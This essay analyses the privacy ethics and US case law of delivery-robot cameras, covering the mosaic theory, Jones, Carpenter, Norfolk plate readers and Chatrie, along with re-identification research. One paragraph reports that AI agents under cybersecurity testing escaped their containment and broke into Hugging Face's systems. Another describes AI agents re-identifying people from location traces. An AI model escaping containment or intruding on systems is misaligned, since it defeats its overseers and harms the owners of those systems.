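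The usual explanation of why secret watching is wrong, which goes back to the philosopher Stanley Benn, is that it deceives people about their own situation. The neighbour thinks she is alone, so she acts for reasons that no longer hold. Doyle rejects this explanation but admits that the intuition against the voyeur is hard to dismiss. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) argues that voyeurism involves deceit and broken norms as well as harm, but still ranks it as something like a moral misdemeanour. Anita Allen, in *The Virtuous Spy*, starts from the principle that spying on other adults is wrong unless a good enough end justifies it.

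A robot that discards its images is plainly acceptable if Doyle is right. It may be acceptable even if he is wrong, because steering around a pedestrian involves no deceit and nobody gets a thrill from it. His example of the perfect voyeur gives much less support to a company that stores footage. Nobody can tell that a voyeur is perfect until he is dead and his secrets can no longer come out, and an operator cannot promise today that no employee, thief or court order will ever expose its files.

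In 2007, Jesper Ryberg gave the example of Mrs Aremac ("camera" spelled backwards), an old lady who watches the street from her window. Nobody thinks she violates the privacy of the people below, so Ryberg argued that CCTV cameras which monitor and record the street do not violate it either. Anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference, and the obvious ones are hard to defend. Cameras keep records and their operators are out of sight, but Mrs Aremac could keep a diary and hang net curtains. The robot seems to be an even easier case because, unlike her, it is not a person and takes no interest in what it sees.

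In *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, Lever (2007) replied that the comparison takes the politics out of CCTV by confusing what a government has to justify with what an old lady has to justify. In the published version (2008), she stressed that governments have powers and responsibilities that old ladies lack. Even if cameras prevent crime, there may be less intrusive ways to prevent it, and protecting privacy is part of treating people as free and equal citizens. Her argument applies less directly to a delivery company, which cannot arrest anyone, but it applies much more if the police can get the company's footage just by asking.

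Benjamin Goold, a legal scholar who also replied to Ryberg, argued that cameras in public places can harm several kinds of privacy interest. His earlier work on CCTV discussed what he called the "unobservable observer". People in the street can see Mrs Aremac and wave or glare at her, but they can't tell who is watching through a camera, or whether anyone is. The man outside the clinic can see the robot but not whether a remote worker is looking through it.

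### Wrongs that need no viewer

In Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design, a warder in a central tower can see into every cell but the prisoners can't see him. They have to behave as if he were always looking, so it hardly matters whether he is there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, Michel Foucault's reading of this design dominated early discussions of surveillance.

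In 1995, when American planners were proposing highways that would track cars by computer, Jeffrey Reiman argued that the danger lay in making all of a person's movements visible from a single point, even if each one was already public. People who knew this might avoid lawful but unpopular acts for fear of pressure. They would also lose the option of doing things unobserved, which has value even when no one would disapprove. He thought that such a system insults people by treating them as if their lives did not belong to them, and that in the long run it would make them more conventional in what they think and want. These harms don't require anyone to be looking at a particular moment, but they do depend on records, or at least on people's fear of them.

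Theories of domination go further and apply even to a robot that stores no footage. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, an operator that deletes its footage could start keeping it after a software update, and passersby would see no difference in the robot. One objection is that any pedestrian with a phone could also start filming, so the argument would condemn them too. But Pettit is concerned with unchecked power, and a company has less of it when outsiders can enforce rules against it. His theory therefore supports outside inspection of the robots more than a ban.

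Titus Stahl argues that surveillance is a way of taking part in other people's conversations, and that it stops them from speaking as they intend to. Two patients talking on the pavement choose their words for each other. If a robot's microphone may be recording, they are also speaking to a company, whether they want to or not. This affects them as long as they can't rule out that someone will listen.

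The evidence on whether people really do change their behaviour is mixed. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney published a study of visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which anyone may lawfully read. After the Snowden revelations of June 2013, visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. The study is a before-and-after comparison, so other events may have contributed. But it bears on Posner's claim, because some readers apparently stayed away even though software did most of the collecting that Snowden revealed and no person read most of what it collected.

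Experiments with cameras and fake watchers have given smaller or more ambiguous results. In 2024 Kiley Seymour and colleagues tested 54 students, some of whom knew that cameras in the room were filming them. Those students became aware of faces hidden in a visual display almost a second faster than the others. This suggests that surveillance affects people in ways they don't choose, but the study was small and tested perception, not whether people give up lawful activities. Calo (2010), a legal scholar, argued that merely believing another person is present puts people in a state of arousal, so machines with human features might inhibit them even when nobody is there. Two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They found that pictures of eyes do not make people more generous. One covered 26 experiments with about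 2,700 people and the other 27 experiments with nearly 20,000.

None of these studies involved a robot that deletes its images. The Wikipedia figures suggest that people respond to what they think an institution could do with a record. If so, deleting the images would reassure people only if they believed it had happened.

### When the observer can answer questions

Vincent Müller turned Posner's point into a dilemma in *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025, written in 2007). A machine that analyses personal data either understands the data, and so breaches privacy, or does not, in which case a human has to finish the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so. The second half does not fit a robot that steers round a pedestrian, because no human has to finish the analysis. It also leaves out machines that act on their own results, such as a gate that stays shut for people the software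 has marked as suspicious.

In *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019), the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr treats a person's privacy as a matter of what others do not know about them. On one influential theory, knowledge requires only true beliefs that come from a reliable process, and Kerr sees no reason why that process must be conscious. His example is the retailer Target, whose software inferred from women's shopping that they were pregnant and used the result for marketing. No employee had to think about any particular woman. His robot example is weaker because Xavier, built at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates its own position in a building, so its beliefs, if they are beliefs, are about itself.

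Kerr's test should also account for how much a belief reveals about a person. "Adult, three metres away, walking left" is a reliable belief about the man outside the clinic, but it reveals almost nothing personal. "A man left the addiction clinic at 10:40" reveals much more, and a model that describes images can produce that sentence without human involvement.

Whether such a model understands the sentence is disputed. Macnish's later argument depends on the answer, but much of the practical problem does not. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has argued that intelligence is the wrong test for an invasion of privacy, although a smarter eavesdropper does pick out more and subtler information. *Nonstandard Observers and the Nature of Privacy* (2014) attributes the difference between human and other observers to our interest in how others see us. By that standard, a machine whose descriptions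 reach other people matters, unlike the cat.

Suppose a company's fleet has stored such descriptions, and an employee asks its AI model whether anyone visits the clinic regularly. The model answers that a man in a grey coat comes on Tuesdays. The employee has not opened any images, and the company could truthfully say that nobody had viewed its footage. Even on the access account, the man has lost privacy, because the employee now knows about him. The difference between storing images and querying them has already come up in *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, a court case about license plate readers.

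Sometimes AI agents access private data without anyone asking them to. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the measures meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to internal data and credentials. Stored footage of a clinic door would be vulnerable to agents like these as well as to curious employees.

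An operator that wants to rely on the argument that nobody looks therefore has to keep people away from the pictures and also make sure that the robot never stores the sentence about the man. Processing on the device does not guarantee this by itself, because a model on the robot can write the sentence as easily as one on a server.

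## Aggregation and the mosaic theory

Most of what a delivery company could store about the man from the addiction clinic is more ordinary than a sentence about his treatment. For example, one robot passes him at a tram stop at 8:10 on Monday, and another passes him outside a bakery on Wednesday. Few people would bother to protect either fact. The mosaic theory concerns what many such facts can reveal when someone collects them.

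### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law through a cocaine case. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of leading a drug ring. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove, but they attached it after the warrant had expired, and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply. They tracked the Jeep round the clock for 28 days. At trial, prosecutors used the pattern of his short trips to tie him to a house where police had found $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine.

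The government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Maynard* (2010), Judge Douglas Ginsburg replied that the officers in *Knotts* had followed a single journey. He asked what a reasonable person expects strangers actually to do, not what they lawfully could do, and concluded that the chance of a stranger seeing all of Jones's movements for a month was "essentially nil". He added that a month of movements reveals things that no single trip does. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later reveals much more. Never going to a place, such as a church, can also be revealing.

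Ginsburg took the word "mosaic" from the government, which had long argued in national security cases that harmless-looking documents could be dangerous when combined. He also relied on the Supreme Court's ruling about FBI rap sheets.

The judges did not decide whether watching someone by eye for a month would be a search, because they thought it hardly ever happened. They wrote that doing it with photographs would take "a net of video cameras so dense and so widespread" as to catch every movement, plus the staff to piece the pictures together. A large robot fleet would be a step towards such a net, and software can now do much of the work of piecing the pictures together.

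The case reached the Supreme Court as *US v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that a search had occurred. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical intrusion of attaching a device to the Jeep, and that reasoning does not help a pedestrian whom a robot never touches. Support for the mosaic theory came from two concurring opinions.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, mocked Scalia's reliance on eighteenth-century law. He suggested that the nearest equivalent in 1791 would be a constable hiding in someone's coach, which would have required "either a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". He argued that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical. Following Jones for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so people did not expect the police to do it for most crimes. Alito considered short-term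 tracking on public streets acceptable. He declined to say where the line lay, but wrote that it "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more concerned with what the state could learn. A GPS record can show someone's political, religious and sexual associations, and officials can search it years later. She asked whether people expect the government to record their movements in a way that lets it learn such things "more or less at will". She also thought some short-term tracking deserved scrutiny. A trip to an AIDS treatment centre, one of the examples she quoted from a New York court, reveals a lot even if it happens only once, as does the man's visit to the clinic.

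### Three claims in one theory

Lawyers often run together three claims from these opinions:

- The revelation claim is that a collection of observations reveals things that no single observation does.
- The exposure claim is that a month of someone's movements isn't public, because nobody ever sees all of them.
- The cost claim is that people once needed little legal protection against being followed, because following them was so expensive, and that they need more now that it is cheap.

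Surveillance can record more than any stranger would see, reveal private facts when observations are combined, or save money, and any of these can be true without the others. No stranger watches a postman's whole round every day for a month, but someone who did would learn little except that he is a postman. A village shopkeeper who sees all of a neighbour's comings and goings may work out that she is having an affair, so combined observations can be revealing even when one person could ordinarily make them all. Police who switch on a tracker for ten minutes to find a car save a lot of money without building up a picture of anyone's life.

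Ginsburg made the revelation and exposure claims, Alito mostly made the cost claim, and Sotomayor combined revelation with cost. *Much Ado about Mosaics* (Smith, 2013) argues that supporters and critics both overstate the role of aggregation in the concurrences. That seems right about Alito.

The exposure claim is the weakest basis for a rule about robots. It depends on strangers not watching, so, like Harlan's test, it protects people less as more companies send out machines that watch them. The revelation claim does not have this problem, because a record reveals just as much when everyone is used to being recorded.

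### What a combination reveals

Some collections of facts reveal no more than their parts, but the revelation claim can be stated more exactly using probabilities. For a private fact *F* and observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the claim holds when *P*(*F* | *o*ᵢ) is low for every single observation but *P*(*F* | *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) is high.

Suppose 1% of the people who use a street are patients at a clinic there. On any given Tuesday morning, a patient has an 80% chance of being on the street, and anyone else has a 10% chance. If a camera sees a man there on one Tuesday morning, the probability that he is a patient rises from 1% to about 7%. After sightings on two Tuesdays it is 39%, after three 84%, and after four 98%. Each sighting is equally weak evidence on its own, but four together come close to proof.

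This calculation makes inference look easier than it is because it assumes that everyone else turns up at random. People who work on the street are regularly there on Tuesdays too. If they also make up one in a hundred, and are each there nine mornings in ten, then four Tuesday sightings leave only a 38% chance that the man is a patient. To tell him apart from someone who works there, the observer has to look at other days. If the street is under constant watch and he is absent on four Wednesdays, the probability goes back up to about 98%. This is Ginsburg's point about what people do not do. The inference would be harder with a robot fleet than with a GPS tracker or a fixed camera, because the man may have been there on Wednesday when no robot was.

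Combining observations can also reveal patterns that no single frame could show, however sharp, such as a person's weekly visits to the same place.

### How few points single someone out

To learn much about a person from a set of records, someone must first be able to tell which record is that person's. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how easy this is, using fifteen months of phone data that located 1.5 million people by the hour and the nearest phone mast. For 95% of people, four points picked at random from their record were enough to distinguish it from everyone else's.

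They then blurred the data by merging neighbouring masts and lengthening the time windows. Uniqueness fell roughly as *E* = *α* − (*v* × *h*)^*β*, where *E* is the share of people who are unique, *v* is the number of masts merged, *h* is the window's length in hours and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* was about one tenth, so doubling the window adds only about 7% to the amount subtracted. An operator who keeps "Tuesday morning, north side of town" instead of an exact time and place therefore protects people's anonymity less than one might expect.

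Some critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small population and that the effect would disappear in data on a whole country. One estimate put uniqueness at about 1% among some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of data on a million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. When they applied the critics' method to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%. The method assumed that everyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person.

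Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure comes from a model, and they could prove only a lower bound of 22%. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found that in data on 100,000 people in Japan, one point singled out about 13% of them, two points about 97%, and three or more nearly everyone.

A location record can be unique to one person without revealing that person's name. In 2007 John Krumm, a computer scientist, took GPS traces from 172 drivers, worked out where they lived and looked up the addresses in a free telephone directory, but found the right name for only about 5% of them. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave a similar task to AI agents. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 consenting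 people in Switzerland. The agents found where each trace clustered at night and during working hours, looked up the buildings, and searched public registers, company websites and social media for someone who fitted both addresses.

The agents named 19 people and were right about 18 of them. The researchers' manual searches had found that only 25 of the 43 could be fully identified from public sources, so the agents correctly named 72% of those who could be identified. The agents' searches averaged $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The sample was small, and the traces were centred on real addresses, although the researchers added false leisure stops to make the task harder. People in large apartment blocks were better protected, since an address shared by a hundred residents does little to identify any one of them. But after a successful match, the rest of the trace becomes a record of a named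 person's movements.

### A worked example with a robot fleet

These studies used phones, which travel with their owners all day. A robot fleet sees people in glimpses, so its records are much thinner. A rough calculation shows how much difference that makes. It rests on these assumptions:

- 100,000 people use the part of the city that the fleet serves.
- Robots sight the man three times a day, and the operator stores the hour and a 200-metre square for each sighting.
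- The operator's software correctly links all his sightings, without knowing his name.
- For any one sighting, one in a hundred of the other people was in the same square during the same hour.

The man's first sighting therefore fits about 1,000 other people. If everyone moved independently, the second would cut this to 10 and the third to an average of 0.1, leaving about a nine-in-ten chance that nobody else fits. But neighbours catch the same tram and colleagues eat lunch in the same places. A more cautious estimate is based on 50 of the 1,000 having routines like his, and each of those 50 having a 30% chance of fitting any given later sighting.

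| Sightings | Others who fit, if everyone moves independently | Others who fit, if 50 people have similar routines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 (end of day one) | 0.1 | 5 |
| 6 (end of day two) | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 (end of day three) | almost 0 | 0.003 |

Even on the cautious version, the record is very probably unique after two days and almost certainly unique after three.

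It takes much longer to learn his habits. Suppose he goes to the clinic once a week, and on each visit there is a one-in-four chance that a robot sees him at the door. After four weeks, there is a 68% chance that the fleet has seen him there at least once, but only a 26% chance that it has seen him at least twice, which would suggest a habit. After twelve weeks, the chance of at least two sightings rises to 84%. His home is easier to find because most days start there, and a week or two of sightings early in the day would probably point to the right block.

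Having few sightings in his record also protects him against some outsiders. A colleague who remembers where he was at a certain hour can use that memory to find his record only if a robot saw him in that hour. With three sightings spread over fourteen waking hours, that happens about one time in five, so the colleague would need around nineteen such memories to get four matches. But someone who knows his home and workplace doesn't need these memories and can look for a record that begins near one and often includes sightings near the other.

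Two of the assumptions overstate the fleet's ability to track the man. Serve Robotics' daily average is only about 18 robots per city, so three sightings a day is too high an estimate almost everywhere in 2026, though driverless cars are numerous enough to come closer in some city centres. Linking sightings is also difficult when people change their coats. If the software makes mistakes, the record mixes several people together, which makes it less accurate but not necessarily less harmful to him.

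### The falling cost of following people

Alito gave no figures for his cost claim. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that a team of five officers following someone covertly by car cost $275 an hour. A GPS tracker cost $10 an hour over a day, $1.43 an hour over a week, and 36 cents an hour over 28 days. Tracking a phone through AT&T for a day cost $5.21 an hour. At these rates, following Jones for four weeks would have cost about $185,000 with officers in cars and $240 with a tracker.

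"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes a rule of thumb that using a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the old one. The rule is attractive because a court can apply it with simple arithmetic. But cost comparisons overlook differences in the information each method collects. Officers following a suspect by car, for example, can see whom the suspect meets, which a tracker can't show. It is also unclear which old technique should be the baseline. Tracking a phone for a day was about 53 times cheaper than a car pursuit but only about twice as cheap as GPS, so a court that had already accepted GPS tracking might find that phone tracking doesn't violate a reasonable expectation of privacy either.

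Their figures cover the cost of following a known suspect but leave out the cost of finding out who someone is. Thees and colleagues' agents spent $2.24 per person they tried to identify, or a little over $5 per correct name. For the price of one hour of covert pursuit in 2014, someone could now run about 120 such searches. A robot operator's tracking costs are harder to state, but the extra cost of watching pedestrians must be close to zero, because the robots have to look at them anyway.

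In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr (not Ian Kerr) argues more broadly that when a new technology gives the police much more power, courts tend to tighten the rules until the old balance returns. When it helps criminals instead, courts tend to loosen them. He compares judges to a driver who adjusts the accelerator on hills to keep a steady speed. On this account, judges who restrict long-term tracking are restoring the privacy that people had when such tracking was expensive.

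This theory explains the concurrences in *Jones* well, but it is less helpful as a guide to what judges should do, because it assumes without showing that the old balance was right. Some people had very little privacy before computers, including residents of small villages and anyone the police could easily spare an officer to follow. The theory is also about the state, and the delivery company has no old balance with the man to restore, because companies had little reason to follow pedestrians.

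### Which sightings to count

Orin Kerr is also the mosaic theory's best-known critic. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he accepts the aim of restoring the balance but calls the theory an "awkward halfway measure". Courts have traditionally asked whether each step the police take is a search. The mosaic theory adds a category of conduct that is a search only when there is enough of it, and Kerr thinks judges have no principled way to decide how much is enough.

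He points out that the three opinions use different standards. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might see, Alito asked what would surprise people about police methods, and Sotomayor asked how much the government could find out at will. Few people know enough about police work to apply Alito's test consistently. The fleet in the example might pass Alito's test and fail Sotomayor's, because it records only a few moments of the man's day but still reveals where he lives.

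Courts applying the mosaic theory must also decide how much tracking is too much and which periods to count together. If 28 days is too long, Orin Kerr asks, what about 14 days, or 3.6? If the police use a tracker for one hour a day over 28 days, is that 28 days of tracking or 28 hours? If they track a suspect for five days, stop, and track him again for three days several years later, do the periods add up? He also asks whether to combine tracking by different methods, or by state and federal officers in separate investigations. Scalia had made a similar complaint in *Jones*, asking about two days of tracking a seller of stolen electronics and six months of tracking a suspected terrorist.

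These questions are even harder to answer for robots. The man was seen 84 times over four weeks, for four seconds each time, which could count as 28 days of monitoring or as less than six minutes. Orin Kerr also asks who has to do the aggregating. If a company gathers the data for its own reasons and the police later analyse it, it is not obvious which act would be the search.

Later rulings suggest he was right to expect trouble. Fairbanks (2021), in *Masterpiece or Mess*, found that the highest court in Massachusetts required a warrant for more than six hours of phone location records, while a New York court thought obtaining two days of records was not a search. The Massachusetts judges gave little reason for choosing six hours except that a clear line is useful. If officers cross a vague line in good faith, a court may still admit the evidence, so the theory might not help the defendants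 it is meant for.

His objection is much weaker against limits set by legislatures and companies. Judges have to derive a numerical limit from the Constitution, but a legislature can choose one, as it does with speed limits. An operator can also count linked sightings exactly, which officers following a car in 1983 could not. The hardest of his questions is probably how long old sightings should count, and an operator can settle that by deleting them.

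Judges can also take aggregation into account without counting days. Orin Kerr suggests treating a technique as always a search or never one. *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), by the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron, supports a similar approach. Under their test, as described in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), a survey of later rulings, courts would ask whether a technology could support broad and indiscriminate surveillance, based on what it can do, how widely it can spread and what it costs. Cameras on a city-wide fleet would almost certainly meet this test, even if the police wanted only ten minutes of footage. The police would then need a warrant even for a clip of a single road accident, unless the court made an exception.

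In *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory* (2015), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz surveyed large samples of American adults to test whether the public cares how long police tracking lasts. Duration made little difference. Most people who thought a month of tracking violated their privacy thought the same about a day, and only a minority answered as the mosaic theory predicts.

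This result counts against Alito's version, which depends on what society expects. It doesn't support the police either, because many respondents also objected to short-term tracking. It has little bearing on the revelation claim, because the number of location points needed to single a person out does not depend on whether people know that number. Someone who has never seen what a location record contains is also poorly placed to judge how much worse thirty days of tracking is than one.

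### Adding up harmless acts

A more basic objection is that if each act is harmless, doing many of them cannot be wrong. Chief Judge David Sentelle made the legal version of this argument when the federal appeals court in Washington refused to reconsider *Maynard*. Three colleagues joined his dissent, including Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court. Sentelle (2010) thought the ruling contradicted *Knotts*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he reasoned that people have zero expectation of privacy in any single movement on the road, and that zeros add up to zero. He also warned that the theory would reach ordinary visual surveillance.

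The arithmetic works only if people's privacy in a collection is the sum of their privacy in its parts. The clinic example shows that it isn't, because the observations from the four Tuesdays together supported a conclusion that none of them supported alone. Similar cases are common outside privacy. For example, fifty telephone calls at night from the same person are harassment, even if each call alone would be a nuisance at most.

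Sentelle's warning about visual surveillance is harder to dismiss. Detectives have always pieced small facts together, and, as Orin Kerr notes, courts used to regard this as good police work. Combining facts can't be wrong in itself, or ordinary detective work would be wrong too. A plausible limit is that combining facts requires a reason, such as evidence against a particular person, and a stronger reason when the result is more intimate. A detective with a suspect has such a reason, but a company that combines sightings of everyone in case they prove useful does not.

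The objection is also weaker against a fleet than against a police tail, because someone at the company has to decide that the software will link a pedestrian seen on Monday to one seen on Wednesday. Linking them is a separate act with its own purpose, and one can criticize it without finding fault with either sighting. When several companies hold one sighting each, whoever buys and combines their data is mainly responsible.

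In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that people can keep a right to privacy over things they reveal without meaning to, so someone can violate that right just by inferring a private fact from public ones. They reject the view that a person who makes information public gives up any right to privacy in it and in whatever follows from it. The man outside the clinic showed people his coat and face as he walked to his bus stop, but he did not mean to tell anyone about his treatment.

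This conflicts with Thomson's view that merely knowing a fact about someone never violates their rights. It also seems to make wrongdoers of people who can't help noticing things. A neighbour who sees the man at the same door every Tuesday may guess the reason without trying to, and it would be strange to say that she had violated his rights just by guessing. Blaming people only for inferences they set out to make avoids this problem. It would cover a company that has its software search for patients, and also one that has it sort pedestrians into categories for advertisers when inferences about health are a predictable result.

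An account based on revealing private facts does not easily cover mistaken inferences. If the man went to the clinic on four Tuesdays to repair its boiler, the software may list him as a patient with high confidence. The company would then have revealed nothing true about him, but an insurer that bought the list would treat him as badly as if he were a patient.

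## How courts have applied the theory to location records and street cameras

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court turned the reasoning of the *Jones* concurrences into law. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies suspected Timothy Carpenter and obtained his location records from his phone companies without a warrant. A phone connects to nearby masts all day, and the companies log these connections for business purposes such as finding weak spots in their networks. One company provided 127 days of records and the other provided two days, for a total of 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. Each point placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, but that was enough to put him near the robberies.

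Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", including their movements in public. He drew on the revelation, exposure and cost claims. He noted that a phone, unlike a car, goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. He added that because phone companies keep records on everyone, police can trace the past movements of a person whom nobody suspected at the time.

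Chief Justice Roberts limited the ruling in Carpenter v. United States in two ways that lawyers have argued over in later cases. He held that obtaining seven days of cellphone location records was a search, but he left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be. He also wrote that the ruling did not call into question conventional surveillance tools, such as security cameras.

### Baltimore and Norfolk

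In 2020 a contractor for the Baltimore police flew planes that photographed about 90% of the city for around twelve hours a day. The contract limited the resolution, so each person appeared as a blurred dot. The contractor kept the pictures for 45 days, or longer if a legal case needed them. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local activist group, sued.

By the time the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, heard the case, the city had ended the programme because of its mixed results but still held some of the pictures. In 2021 the judges ruled eight to seven that police needed a warrant to look through the pictures. The majority reasoned that the dots gave people little protection, because police could use other information to work out who a dot was and then follow it. They compared the programme to fitting everyone in Baltimore with an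 ankle monitor, at least outdoors and in daylight. They accepted that people expect security cameras on city streets, and that an officer might follow them for a while.

The Fourth Circuit's decision on Baltimore's surveillance planes went further than *Carpenter* in one respect, because the planes recorded people only outdoors. It also helps answer Orin Kerr's question about who has to aggregate the data. In both cases, a company collected the data, and the court held that the search occurred when police accessed it.

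Norfolk, Virginia, is a harder case. Its police use 176 Flock Safety license plate readers, which photograph nearly every car that passes in one direction, day and night. Software records each car's plate, make, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, and officers can search by plate or by description. The system kept the data for 30 days until July 2025, when a new state law led the city to cut the period to 21.

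In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, who had sued the city over its license plate cameras. The cameras had photographed their cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. The security writer Bruce Schneier had reported higher counts for roughly the same period, 526 and 849, in *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (2025). The plaintiffs thought the court's figures were too low because they left out partial plates, and the city thought they were too high because they included duplicates taken seconds apart. Davis assumed the plaintiffs were right and still found only two or three full matches a day for each car. When a car was seen several times in a day, the sightings averaged two and a half to three and a half miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart.

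Police had never looked up either plate outside the lawsuit, so Davis held that the plaintiffs could challenge the taking and storing of the photographs but not searches of the database. He then applied two tests.

Under one test, whether there was a search depends on what the police did with the images. They took separate photographs of plates, which the law requires drivers to display, and stored them. A collection of photographs that nobody has looked at or analysed reveals nothing about anyone's movements, so under this test there was no search. The test is a legal version of the view that a machine cannot invade privacy until a person looks. Davis said that the city would win on this test, but he did not decide whether it was the right one. A weakness of the test is that people could challenge a database only after police had looked them up, and most would never find out that this had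 happened.

Under his other test, Davis considered what the database could reveal if police did search it. The 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters, in a city of 66 square miles with about 1,700 miles of road. He compared the result to laying a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it over every aerial picture of Baltimore. The cameras record a car at a junction and then lose sight of it, and the system doesn't consistently show where a trip began or ended. Davis concluded that the cameras could not capture the whole of anyone's movements. Asked when such a network would become too intrusive, he answered that in Norfolk it was "not today". In a footnote, he acknowledged that cameras on one street corner after another might produce something closer to the GPS tracking in *Jones*.

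The capability test is the better one for robots because it covers the data an operator holds, whether or not an employee has viewed it. But Davis applied it to the share of a person's movements that the cameras caught, and a small share can still reveal a lot. He accepted that a well-placed camera could link a driver to one church or one business. He reasoned, however, that the constitutional concern in the earlier cases was about learning all such facts, and that police could lawfully make the same link with a camera on a pole beside a church. That is a fair reading of the precedents, but it would do little for the man leaving the addiction clinic, who could be harmed by a record of that one visit even if his visits to the gym and church stayed private.

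The plaintiffs also argued that a search occurs if police could combine the plate data with other information to reconstruct someone's movements. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" argument, reasoning that the more extra work police have to do, the less the tracking can be attributed to the cameras. In Baltimore, by contrast, the pictures already contained each person's whole track, and officers only had to identify the person.

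### Two hours of phone records

Five months later, the Supreme Court put Davis's reasoning in doubt in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Surveillance footage and witnesses suggested that he was talking on a phone, so police got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search its records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery.

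The records came from Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor it was on. Google first supplied an hour of data on 19 users without their names. Officers picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle. The officers then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

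On 29 June 2026 six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. The government had argued that two hours was too short to reveal much, since a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show the reason for the visit. Kagan disagreed, citing Sotomayor's list of trips that people consider private, such as one to an abortion clinic. Police with a database like Google's can also pick such a place and see who went there.

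Kagan argued more generally that the Court had never limited Fourth Amendment protection to cases where an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI's recording of just 18 minutes of conversation in *Katz* was also a search. She thought a time limit meant especially little when police could use hindsight to choose the two hours from a record of everything. She also objected that a time limit would raise the same counting problems that Orin Kerr had found in the mosaic theory.

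The justices did not decide whether the warrant was good enough. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sotomayor thought it plainly wasn't, at least after the first stage, because officers chose for themselves whose data to examine further. That question is back before the Fourth Circuit. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have argued there that the warrant was too broad.

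Kagan's treatment of *Knotts*, the beeper case, is the part of the opinion that matters most for street cameras. She gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not help the government. First, the beeper was a crude device, and the justices in 1983 had reserved the question of more sweeping surveillance. Second, the case concerned a car on public roads, in plain view, while people carry phones indoors. Some of the nine users' records showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

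A plate reader or a pavement robot captures only what is in plain view outdoors, so a judge could accept everything Kagan wrote about phones and still apply *Knotts* to it. A judge could also decide that a city-wide camera network is so unlike the beeper in *Knotts* that the case does not apply. Kagan did not choose between these positions, and did not need to.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have dropped the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test. He asked why tracking people digitally for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer could follow them for just as long. In his view, the records were Chatrie's property and therefore "effects," which the Fourth Amendment protects by name. Google's terms described them as the user's information, and users could edit or delete them. Storing the records with Google did not give up ownership,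 he reasoned, just as people who hand their keys to a valet still own the car.

This approach gives bystanders almost no protection. The man outside the clinic has no agreement with the delivery company and cannot edit or delete its footage, which under ordinary principles belongs to the company. Part of Kagan's reasoning has the same limitation, since she also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal. But Carpenter won even though he had never seen the records his phone companies kept.

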